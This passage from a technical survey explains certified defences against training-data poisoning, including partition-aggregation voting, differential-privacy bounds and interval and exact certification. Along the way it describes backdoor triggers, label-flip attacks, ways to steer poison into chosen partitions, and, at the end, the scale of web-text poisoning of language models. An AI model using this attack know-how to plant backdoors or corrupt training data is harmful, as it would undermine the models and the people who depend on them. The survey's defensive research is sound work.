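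4. The winner therefore stays ahead of the rival, or wins a tie, as long as the original gap was at least $2\rho$. If the rival has the lower class number, it would win a tie, and the gap has to be at least $2\rho + 1$.

The certified radius is the largest $\rho$ that meets this condition against every rival:

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

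The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival has the lower class number and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 base models split their votes 30, 12 and 8 among three labels. The winner leads by 18, so nine changes to the training data could move nine votes to the runner-up and produce a tie at 21. Ties go to the label with the lower class number, so the radius is 9 if the winner has the lower number and 8 if the runner-up does. A radius of 9 covers nine insertions but only four altered examples, since each alteration counts as two changes. With $k$ models the radius cannot exceed $k/2$, so even a unanimous vote of 50 models certifies robustness to at most 25 changes.

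A developer has only the data that may already be poisoned. The certificate is still useful, because the proof also works if it starts from the poisoned dataset and ends at the clean one. If a prediction has a radius of 9 and the attacker made at most 9 changes, a vote among models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. The certificate applies to the input exactly as the models receive it, including any trigger, so it does not protect against a sticker that would fool models trained on clean data.

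### What the DPA certificates cover

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They report the median radius, which is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per partition | Median radius | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one base model | Training time per model |
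|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 0.33 min |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 0.27 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 1.49 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 0.58 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | None | 44.52% | 23.20% | 0.30 min |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 2.64 min |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 1.60 min |

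More partitions mean more votes, so the attacker has to change more of them, but each base model has less data to learn from. The extra votes are worth having on MNIST, where a model trained on 20 digits is wrong half the time but 3,000 such models voting together are right on 93% of test images. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to learn from a few examples. Going from 50 to 250 partitions reduced the median radius there from 9 to 5, because the weaker models disagreed more, which shrank the winning margins. With 1,000 partitions there is no median radius, since the vote is wrong on more than half the images even without an attack.

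The best CIFAR-10 result covers nine changes in a training set of 50,000, or 0.018% of the data, at a clean accuracy of about 70%. The MNIST result with 1,200 partitions covers changes to 0.75% of the training data. Training those 1,200 models on one graphics processor would take about 6.5 hours, and training the 50 CIFAR-10 models would take about 1.25 hours, though the developer can train them in parallel.

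### Trusting the images but not the labels

If the attacker can change only labels, the base models can share visual features learned from all the images. Levine and Feizi call this variant semi-supervised DPA, or SS-DPA. The developer first trains a network on all the images without labels to learn these features. Each base model then learns to classify the features using only the labels in its own partition. The developer sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to partitions in turn. Flipping a label doesn't change this order, so it affects exactly one partition.

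Since the base models lose only labels, they stay accurate with far less labeled data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 partitions gave a median radius of 392 flips at a clean accuracy of 89.02%, and the average base model, trained with about 50 labels, was 75.83% accurate. With 50 partitions, clean accuracy rose only slightly, to 90.89%, and the median radius was 25, about the most that 50 votes can certify. Rosenfeld and colleagues' method of randomly flipping labels had given a median of 175 on the same dataset. SS-DPA reached a median of 645 flips on MNIST with 3,000 partitions and 176 on the traffic signs with 400.

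Levine and Feizi tested an extreme case in which every label has its own partition. To tell handwritten 1s from 7s, they sorted the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using the labels, and each labelled image then voted on which cluster contained the 1s. Clean accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The method is this robust because it uses the labels only to name the two clusters, so an attacker has to corrupt nearly half of them to swap the names. The clusters themselves come from the images, and the certificate holds only if nobody has tampered with those. An attacker who can alter images could corrupt the features that all the base models share.

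### Random samples and fixed partitions

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* proves that bagging's vote stays the same as long as the number of inserted, deleted or altered training examples is below a threshold. The proof works for any training algorithm, and no larger threshold can be guaranteed without assumptions about the algorithm. On MNIST, the method classified 91.1% of test images correctly with a guarantee that changing 100 training examples would not alter the prediction.

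The samples are random, so the developer has to estimate the vote from a limited number of models, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoned examples | Certified accuracy, DPA | Certified accuracy, random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 46% | Less than 40% |
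| 20 | About 34% | Less than 25% |
| Chance of error | None | 0.1% |

The comparison slightly favours DPA, because the work on random samples covers a more general kind of attack. Both kinds of certificate apply to an attacker who only inserts examples, which is probably the most realistic case.

In principle, random samples should do slightly better than disjoint partitions, because several poisoned points may fall into the same random sample, whereas the DPA proof has to assume that each one spoils a different model. Levine and Feizi calculate that the advantage is small. With 60,000 training examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, the flips reach 15.4% of models trained on random samples and at most 16.7% of models trained on disjoint partitions. A developer who uses random samples also has to allow for sampling error, and reducing it means training more models.

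### Finite Aggregation

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Finite Aggregation improves on this by spreading each example over several models. The developer hashes the training set into $kd$ small partitions instead of $k$, copies each partition into $d$ of $kd$ training subsets, and trains one model on each subset. Each model still trains on $1/k$ of the data, and each example is still in the training data of $1/k$ of the models.

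The gain comes from knowing how the $d$ models that share a partition voted. An attacker who poisons that partition may control all $d$ votes, but some of them may already have gone to the runner-up or to another label, so changing them gains the attacker less. Write $v_j(c)$ for the share of the models using partition $j$ that voted for the winner, and $v_j(c')$ for the share that voted for the rival. Poisoning the partition narrows the gap, measured as a share of all votes, by at most

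$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + v_j(c) - v_j(c')\right)$$

If all $d$ models voted for the winner, this value is $2/k$, the same as in DPA. If half voted for the winner and a quarter for the rival, it is $1.25/k$. To certify a prediction against $r$ changes, the developer adds up the $r$ largest of these values over all partitions and checks that the sum is no greater than the gap. The $r$ largest values correspond to the attacker's best choice of partitions.

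Suppose that Finite Aggregation with $d=4$ splits the votes of 200 models in the same proportions as the earlier vote of 30, 12 and 8 out of 50. The gap between the top two classes is then 0.36 of the vote. An average partition lets the attacker narrow this gap by $1.36/50$, so the certificate would cover 13 changes if every partition were average. The attacker will choose partitions that narrow the gap by more than average, so the true radius lies between 9, the radius for DPA, and 13.

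Finite Aggregation's certified accuracy was up to 3.05 percentage points higher than DPA's on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs, with the same clean accuracy. These gains are modest given that the developer has to train $d$ times as many models.

### Run-off election

A base model that votes for a losing label still provides useful information, because it also scores the two leading labels. *Run-Off Election* (2023) uses these scores in a second round of voting. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the top two labels. In the second round, every base model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher.

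In the example, the eight models that chose the third label now pick between the other two. If six of them prefer the winner, the count becomes 36 to 14, and the lead grows from 18 votes to 22. A certificate for this scheme has to cover both attacks that change the second-round votes and attacks that change which labels reach the second round. The second round requires no extra training, and developers can add it to DPA or Finite Aggregation. Wang and Feizi (2023) report in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it increases the certified bounds of both.

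### Certifying many predictions together

The certified accuracies above assume that the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned points for each test image, using the whole budget each time. A real attacker usually has to choose one set, which then affects every prediction. This restriction makes a large difference to an attacker trying to lower overall accuracy, but none to an attacker with a single target.

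In a simple case, three base models vote on three test images, and each image is classified correctly by two votes to one. Models 1 and 2 are right about the first image, models 2 and 3 about the second, and models 1 and 3 about the third. One poisoned example can flip any one of the three predictions, so the ordinary certified accuracy at a budget of one is zero. But that example changes only one model, and each model casts a deciding vote on only two images, so one image always stays correct. A collective certificate would therefore guarantee an accuracy of one third.

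Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute the largest number of predictions that an attacker can change at once. To do this, they write the attacker's choice of which examples to poison as an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. They also propose hash bagging, which picks each model's sample with a hash instead of random draws. In ordinary bagging, an example can by chance land in an unusually large number of samples, which would make a poisoned copy of it unusually powerful. The hash controls how many models can train on each example and adds almost no overhead.

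*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) states a collective certificate specifically for DPA and uses it to extend voting to generated text by treating each token as a separate classification.

### Counting how many flips each model can withstand

DPA's proof pessimistically assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change any base model's vote to any label the attacker likes. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead compute, for each base model and each label, how many label flips within the partition it would take to change the model's vote to that label. Finding the smallest total number of flips that changes enough votes to alter the ensemble's prediction is then a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly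 at this size.

In the vote of 30, 12 and 8, with ties going to the winner, the attacker needs to change ten votes. If changing each vote takes at least three flips, the attack requires at least 30 flips and the certificate covers 29, compared with 9 under DPA's assumption.

Finding the price of a vote requires knowing exactly how the model depends on its labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can calculate this for infinitely wide neural networks, a theoretical limit in which a network behaves like the kernel models that Granziol studied. In the simplest case, with two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$ and strong regularisation, the prediction for an input $x$ is

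$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i y_i\,Q(x, x_i)\Big)$$

where $Q$ measures similarity. Every training label casts a vote, weighted by how similar its image is to $x$. The cheapest attack flips the labels that contribute most to the winning side, one after another, until the sign changes. Counting these flips gives the model's exact radius, whereas DPA's formula gives only a lower limit.

With this more precise accounting, using many partitions can reduce the number of label flips certified. On CIFAR-10, using kernel regression with a strong ridge penalty, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 flips with 10 partitions but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median fell from 356 flips with 12 partitions to 82 with 1,200. A single kernel model trained on all of CIFAR-10 could certify some test images against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas the SS-DPA certificate with 1,000 partitions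 can never exceed 500. A strongly regularised model already limits the effect of each label, but this protection is lost when the partitions are very small, because a single flip may then be enough to change a base model's vote.

The result depends on the strength of the regularisation. When it was weak, adding partitions increased the median at first, as it did for Levine and Feizi. The certificates with few partitions also don't beat the best earlier figure on CIFAR-10, the 392 flips of SS-DPA with 1,000 partitions, even though both groups used the same pretrained image features. Levine and Feizi's median covers all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues leave out misclassified ones, which can only raise theirs. So the exact method certifies more robustness for a given kind of model than DPA's formula does, but it hasn't produced the most robust classifier.

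The guarantee is also exact only for networks of infinite width. The output of a real network whose narrowest layer has width $w$ may differ from the infinite-width output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, so the guarantee might not hold for an image close to the decision boundary.

### Voting on graphs

Partitioning works when the dataset still contains enough information after the developer splits it, but splitting a graph often leaves too little. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's subject from its own features and its neighbours. An attacker may flip known labels or add and remove edges.

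In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that DPA's proof carries over to labels and edges if the rule that assigns each item to a partition doesn't depend on any other item the attacker could change. They hash the nodes' features, which they assume to be clean. But the base models have too little to learn from. On Cora-ML, a standard citation network with seven subjects, 281 partitions leave each base model with four labels on average. Even with 80 partitions, accuracy is only about 40%, compared with 79% for one model trained on the whole graph. Dividing the edges among more than 50 partitions leaves almost no connections in any of them. A model that ignored the edges would then do as well, and edge poisoning couldn't affect it.

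Gosch and colleagues address this by filling in the missing labels or edges separately within each partition. For labels, they spread the few known labels along the edges to neighbouring nodes, then train a model on the result and add its most confident predictions as further labels. For edges, they train a model on the sparse partition and connect nodes that it confidently places in the same class. A poisoned item still affects only one vote, because each partition is filled in using only its own share of the labels or edges. Filling in the missing information typically restored clean accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and certified accuracy fell much more slowly as the attack grew.

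The method assumes that connected nodes usually belong to the same class, which is true of citation networks but not of all networks. Adding edges also takes a lot of computation, and Gosch and colleagues could not scale that part to large graphs, although they could scale the label certificate.

### Running times on a larger dataset

Most tests of voting have used small images and small datasets. Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They compared votes among 3 to 16 smaller networks with a single large network trained on all the images.

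Training $k$ models on $1/k$ of the data each takes about as long as training one model of the same size on everything. Prediction takes more computation, because every input has to go through all $k$ models. Wang and Feizi reason that a model trained on less data needs less capacity, so they divide the width of each layer by $\sqrt{k}$. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so in theory $k$ narrow models together need the same amount of computation as one wide model.

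| Models | Total training time | Training time per model | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 28.9 seconds |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 0.4 hours | 47.2 seconds |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 0.2 hours | 119.4 seconds |

Training became faster, but prediction took eight times as long with 16 models. Some parts of the network, such as the final layer that chooses among 1,000 classes, don't shrink with the square of the width. Processing more images at a time reduced prediction time for the 16 models to 77.9 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for the single model. The vote was also much less accurate than the single model on this difficult task, although Wang and Feizi cite a conjecture that voting is nearly optimal when each base model is trained on as little data as possible.

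### Why voting can help beyond its certificate

With 16 models, DPA's certificate can cover at most eight changes. Wang and Feizi tested DPA against much larger attacks. As a trigger, they put a black square, either 16 pixels or one pixel wide, in the centre of randomly chosen training images, and they changed those images' labels to the target class. The table shows how often a test image with the trigger received the target label.

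| Poisoned images | Average per base model | Large patch, single model | Large patch, vote of 16 | One pixel, single model | One pixel, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 70.27% | 22.51% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 64 | 4 | 85.22% | 56.71% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| 128 | 8 | 95.04% | 83.50% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 384 | 24 | 98.27% | 97.25% | 0.52% | 0.20% |
| 1,281 | 80 | 99.49% | 99.00% | 67.36% | 0.35% |
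| 3,843 | 240 | 99.76% | 99.61% | 80.89% | 2.13% |

Rates of 0.1% to 0.3% are about what ordinary errors would produce, since one test image in a thousand belongs to the target class.

In practice it takes more than one poisoned example to change a base model's vote, so the majority can stay correct with more than eight poisoned images. The vote's advantage over a single model needs another explanation, because the hash spreads the poison evenly and each base model trains on the same share of poisoned data as the single model. Wang and Feizi argue that the number of poisoned images matters as well as their share. A model that sees only two images with the patch tends to memorise them rather than learn that the patch means the target class. They call this "poisoning overfitting".

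A model needs far fewer poisoned images to learn the general rule for the large patch than for the single pixel. With the patch, about eight per base model were enough to make the attack work most of the time, and with 80 per model the vote offered almost no protection. With the single pixel, the model trained on all the data did not learn the rule from 384 poisoned images but did from 1,281. Splitting those 1,281 among the 16 base models gave each only about 80, and the attack almost never worked against the vote.

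This extra protection therefore depends on the attack, unlike the certificate. Wang and Feizi used simple triggers that weren't designed to defeat a vote, and they point out that attackers could look for poison that a model learns from very few examples. An attacker might also try to concentrate the poison in nine of the 16 partitions, enough for a majority. If the hash is the sum of the pixel values, changing a pixel or two could move an image into a chosen partition. Wang and Feizi instead multiply each pixel value by a random weight, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number. This makes it harder for an attacker who doesn't know the weights to choose the partition. The certificate needs no such precaution, because its proof assumes that every poisoned example is in the partition where it does the most damage.

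## Gradient clipping and differential privacy

Voting keeps a poisoned example away from most models. A developer who wants to train only one model can instead limit how much each example contributes to every training step. The usual method comes from privacy research, which aims to stop a model from revealing whether a person's record was in its training data. If a model hardly depends on any one record, it reveals little about that record, and an attacker who controls the record has little influence over the model.

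### Clipping each gradient and adding noise

Abadi and colleagues published differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, in 2016. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $B$ examples and compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example's loss separately.
2. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a chosen limit $C$, shorten it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
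3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by $B$.
4. Move the parameters against the result, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$.

In one line, with $z$ a vector of standard normal noise,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \sigma C z\right)$$

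The Huber loss limits the effect of a large residual but not of an extreme input. Clipping limits the effect of both because it caps the norm of the whole gradient. Replacing one example changes a step by at most $2\eta C/B$, which is 0.002 with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$, clipping threshold $C = 1$ and batch size $B = 100$. However, $k$ poisoned examples whose gradients point in the same direction can have $k$ times the effect of one. Changing a step also alters the parameters used to compute every later gradient, and in a deep network those small differences can grow. Clipping therefore limits an example's direct contribution to each step, but does not by itself give a useful limit on how much poisoning can change the final model.

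Noise added at every step hides the influence that poisoned points still have after clipping. The same new parameters could have come from the clean batch or the poisoned one, with somewhat different probabilities. Randomised smoothing uses the same idea, but it adds the noise to the data and usually needs many models.

Noise reduces accuracy more in large models because it affects every parameter. With a million parameters and $\sigma = 1$, the noise vector has a length of about $1{,}000C$, while the sum of 100 clipped gradients has a length of at most $100C$. Larger batches help because the sum of the gradients grows while the noise stays the same size. The loss of accuracy can also be greater for some groups of people than for others.

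### What differential privacy promises

Let $M$ be a randomised training algorithm. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, changing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%, so a 1% chance becomes at most about 1.1%. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the same change could multiply the probability by up to about 20. The term $\delta$ is a small amount by which the probability may exceed this bound.

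Clipping without noise doesn't satisfy this definition. If the random seed is fixed, training on $D$ always gives the same model, and training on $D'$ will usually give a slightly different one. The first model then has probability 1 under $D$ and 0 under $D'$, and no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the ratio.

### From privacy to a limit on poisoning

An attacker who changes $k$ examples can be treated as changing them one at a time. If $\delta = 0$, each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so all $k$ together multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this property, called group privacy, to bound what an attacker can achieve. Inserting, deleting or altering an example counts as one change in that paper, whereas an alteration counts as two in the certificates for partition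 aggregation.

Let $c(\theta) \ge 0$ be a cost that the attacker wants to make small, such as the squared distance between the trained model and a model the attacker chose. Let $J(D)$ be its average over the randomness of training on the clean data $D$, and let $J(\tilde D)$ be the same average for the poisoned data $\tilde D$.

1. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under its tail probabilities, so $J(D) = \int_0^\infty P(c(M(D)) > a)\,da$.
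2. For each value of $a$, the models with a cost above $a$ form a set. Group privacy gives $P(c(M(D)) > a) \le e^{k\varepsilon} P(c(M(\tilde D)) > a)$.
3. Integrating both sides over $a$ gives $J(D) \le e^{k\varepsilon} J(\tilde D)$, or

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

With $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker cannot push the expected cost below $e^{-1}$ (about 37%) of its clean value. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the limit is $e^{-30}$ of the clean value, about one part in ten trillion, which is too low to provide useful protection.

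| Examples changed | Lowest possible cost, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% of the clean value | 37% | 5% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.005% | Effectively zero |
| 100 | 0.005% | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |

Solving for $k$ gives a lower bound on the number of changes an attacker needs. Halving the cost takes at least 7 changes when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but when $\varepsilon = 3$ the theorem does not rule out halving it with one change. If the attacker instead wants to raise the model's loss, $k$ changes can multiply the expected loss by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

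DP-SGD normally has a $\delta$ above zero, and the guarantee is then weaker. Ma and colleagues need the cost to have a maximum, $\bar c$, and show that

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\left(J(D) + \frac{\bar c\,\delta}{e^\varepsilon - 1}\right) - \frac{\bar c\,\delta}{e^\varepsilon - 1}$$

Suppose the clean cost is half the maximum, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. After ten changes, the lower limit is about 37% of the clean cost. At 86 changes it reaches zero, and the theorem no longer rules out a completely successful attack. With $\delta = 0$, the limit never reaches zero.

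These bounds apply to an average over possible training runs and don't certify any single prediction. Rose and Oprea describe later work that partly addresses this limitation. Liu and colleagues (2023) obtained guarantees for individual predictions from a tighter analysis of group privacy. Saxena and colleagues (2026) used privacy profiles, which give the $\delta$ for each $\varepsilon$, to analyse methods built from many noisy steps, such as DP-SGD.

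### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked two older kinds of private training. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the training loss. Output perturbation trains a model normally and then adds noise to its parameters. Noise on the scale of the stability bound for L2 penalties can hide the replacement of one example, which helps explain why output perturbation can work.

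The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise the developer would draw. The strongest of four attacks first let every example change but penalized the total change. It then chose the $k$ examples that had changed most and adjusted only those, using gradient steps that accounted for the noise.

One test used logistic regression with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients. The attacker wanted the model to classify a cluster of ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. Changing up to 100 records brought the attacker's loss below 0.69, the value for a model that is undecided about those patients. Another test used ridge regression with $\varepsilon = 1$ to predict the quality of 1,598 red wines. Changing 100 of the records, or 6.3%, moved the predicted rating of a very poor wine substantially towards the top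 of the scale. The theorem gives no useful guarantee against an attack of that size, since it allows the attacker's loss to fall by a factor of $e^{100}$.

Yet the attacks did much less damage than the theorem permits. In a synthetic task with 317 points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker tried to steer the model towards chosen parameters by minimising an objective. Its value was 3.43 after the attacker changed ten points and 1.20 after changing all 317, where the theorem would allow it to fall almost to zero. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attack may be too weak, or that the bound may be loose because it depends only on the privacy property and not on how the model learns. The second explanation is plausible because these models also had an L2 penalty, which limits influence even without added noise.

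### Testing clipping and noise separately

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, started from the gradients of poisoned images rather than the privacy guarantee. They overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and trained on the result. The gradients of the poisoned images were larger than those of clean ones and tended to point the opposite way. In a backdoor attack that added a small white square to 1% of the images, the difference was large at first but faded as the model learned the trigger.

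They called any method that reduces these differences in size and direction "gradient shaping", and tested the idea with DP-SGD. Many of their settings added too little noise to provide meaningful privacy, and some added no noise at all.

One test of indiscriminate poisoning used a logistic regression model trained on 10,800 pictures of dresses and coats. When the attacker added mislabelled pictures equal to 40% of the clean data, the undefended model lost 2.8% of its accuracy. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 4 reduced the drop to 1.1%. The model did worse with both clipping and added noise than with clipping alone.

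Clipping failed against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. With the same amount of poison, the undefended model lost 17.8% of its accuracy and a model with gradients clipped at 2 lost 21.7%. The attack used 4,320 poisoned examples: 3,970 copies of one coat image, with the rest copied from two dress images. Clipping caps each copy's gradient, but thousands of identical gradients still add up. Hong and colleagues call this poison unrealistic. A search for duplicates would find it, but would not stop an attacker who varied the images slightly.

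The targeted tests used Poison Frogs, in which the attacker slightly changes a correctly labelled image so that the model misclassifies one chosen target. The developer trained the model on clean data, then continued training with the poison included. With one poisoned image per attempt and no defence, the attacker succeeded on 46.58% of targets in a task with shopping records and on 50% in CIFAR-10. The table shows the results with clipping alone and with clipping plus noise, and the share of its accuracy that the model lost because of the defence.

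| Task and model | Success, clipping only | Accuracy lost | Success, clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, logistic regression | 9.33% | Under 10% | 8.97% | Under 10% |
| Clothing, small neural network | 1.33% | 4% | 0% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 21.00% | 48% | 21.21% | 15% |

Clipping did not stop attackers who could use several poisoned points. On the shopping records, they succeeded against at least 94% of targets at every clipping limit. Tightening the limit from 8 to 0.1 lowered the model's accuracy by just 1.1%, but it only raised the average number of poisoned points attackers needed from 1.08 to 5.43.

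Heavy noise reduced these attackers' success to 7.14% against logistic regression and to zero against a small neural network, but the two models lost 74.8% and 61.2% of their accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while the gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass through the data, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

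### Noise, clipping or slower training

In the theorem, the protection comes from privacy, which requires noise. But in Hong and colleagues' tests, much of the benefit appeared with the noise switched off, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Noise itself helped mainly against several poisoned points at once. Where it helped, the models had lost most of their accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether they resisted the poison or failed to learn much. Geiping and colleagues' tests with visible triggers are also evidence against noise as a practical defence, since noisy gradients greatly reduced accuracy and did not stop the logo trigger.

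Some of the benefit may come simply from slower training, because clipping shortens every long gradient, clean or poisoned. With a learning rate of 0.08 and a clipping limit of 0.1, no step can move the parameters by more than 0.008, so a model already trained on clean data stays close to where it started. Ordinary training at a lower learning rate would have a similar effect. Hong and colleagues used one learning rate for each type of model in these tests, so their results can't separate the effect of clipping from that of slower training.

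One of their results shows that the starting model matters. They trained a model on clean shopping records with DP-SGD, then continued with ordinary training on poisoned data. A single poisoned point succeeded 16.67% of the time, even though its gradient was not clipped. The rate was about the same, 17.81%, when they started with an ordinary model and used DP-SGD only during the poisoned phase. With several poisoned points, the attack succeeded every time when DP-SGD came first and 61.64% of the time when ordinary training came first.

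A developer can therefore use clipping as an easy way to hinder small attacks, without aiming for privacy. The guarantee from group privacy requires both a small $\varepsilon$ and few poisoned points, and these experiments on small models don't show that a developer can get that guarantee while keeping good accuracy.

### Following every possible training run

Clipping without noise can still support a guarantee if the developer computes it for one particular training run. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, do this by tracking a range for each parameter, wide enough to contain every value it could reach under any poisoning within the budget. At the start, each range is a single number. Every training step then widens the ranges:

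1. Pass each example through the network using ranges in place of numbers, to find the lowest and highest possible outputs.
2. Work backwards in the same way to find a range for each example's gradient.
3. Combine these into a range for the average gradient, allowing for up to $n$ poisoned examples in the batch.
4. Update the range of each parameter.

If an attacker can replace examples with anything, the gradients need clipping, because a single replacement could otherwise widen the ranges without limit. Sosnin and colleagues clip each coordinate to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, which suits ranges better than limiting the gradient's total length. To find the highest possible average gradient for one parameter, they replace the $n$ lowest gradients in the batch with $\kappa$ and take the average. To find the lowest, they replace the $n$ highest with $-\kappa$.

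Suppose a batch has five examples whose gradients for one parameter are −0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with $\kappa = 1$. The average is 0.1. If one example may be poisoned, the highest possible average is $(0.7 + 1)/5 = 0.34$ and the lowest is $(0.2 - 1)/5 = -0.16$. In a batch of 500 with the same mix of gradients, the range would be only 0.0974 to 0.1024. At the next step the parameters are uncertain, so even the gradients of clean examples become ranges, and the uncertainty builds up.

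After the last step, the developer checks whether a prediction stays the same for every combination of parameters within the final ranges. If it does, no poisoning within the budget could have changed it. When poisoning means replacing examples, this also works if the available data are already poisoned, as it does with partition aggregation. Unlike a guarantee from differential privacy, the result is certain and needs no noise, but it holds only for this dataset and this training run. The random starting parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate must stay the same.

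Tracking the ranges typically adds less than twice the ordinary running time, far less than training hundreds of models for a vote would. But the ranges are loose, because the calculation picks the worst poisoned examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. It also allows $n$ poisoned examples in every batch, although the final certificate covers only $n$ in the whole dataset. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data. The ranges are especially loose for the standard loss in tasks with several classes.

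### Solving for the worst attack exactly

Mixed-integer programming, a method for optimisation problems that combine ordinary numbers with yes-or-no choices, can remove this looseness. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's changes, every gradient step and the final test as one such problem. Each training example has a yes-or-no variable that records whether the attacker has changed it. The same variable applies throughout training, so the attacker can't switch to different examples for different parameters.

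As the solver runs, it keeps track of the most damaging attack it has found and a proven limit on the damage any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the limit, the developer knows the exact worst case and has the attack that causes it. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still a valid certificate, though a looser one.

All the tests used a model with a single linear layer and at most about a dozen parameters, and allowed the solver one hour on eight processor threads.

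| Dataset | Training examples | Input features | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 examples with any values in a permitted range |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | Shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
| Two interlocking half-moons | 100 | 9 | Flip a varying number of labels |

On the diabetes data, the worst attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. On the half-moons, the solver could prove the exact worst case only for up to five label flips. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100, few enough that a computer can retrain this tiny model on every one. The number rises to about 75 million for five labels and 1.2 billion for six. Sosnin and colleagues wrote a separate search that tries every choice when the budget is very small. For larger budgets, it passes any stronger attack it finds to the solver.

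Faster methods based on ranges, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified 0% accuracy in all these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, where each poisoned example makes up a large share of a batch. The exact method works on such datasets but becomes too slow as the model, the training run or the poisoning budget grows. Its guarantees also assume a fixed random seed, so a developer who retrains with a different seed must solve the whole problem again.

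## Language models trained on poisoned text

Researchers have tested most poisoning defences on image classifiers and linear models. Large language models train on far more data, and strangers wrote much of it. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the public web. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of instructions, conversations or human preferences. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset.

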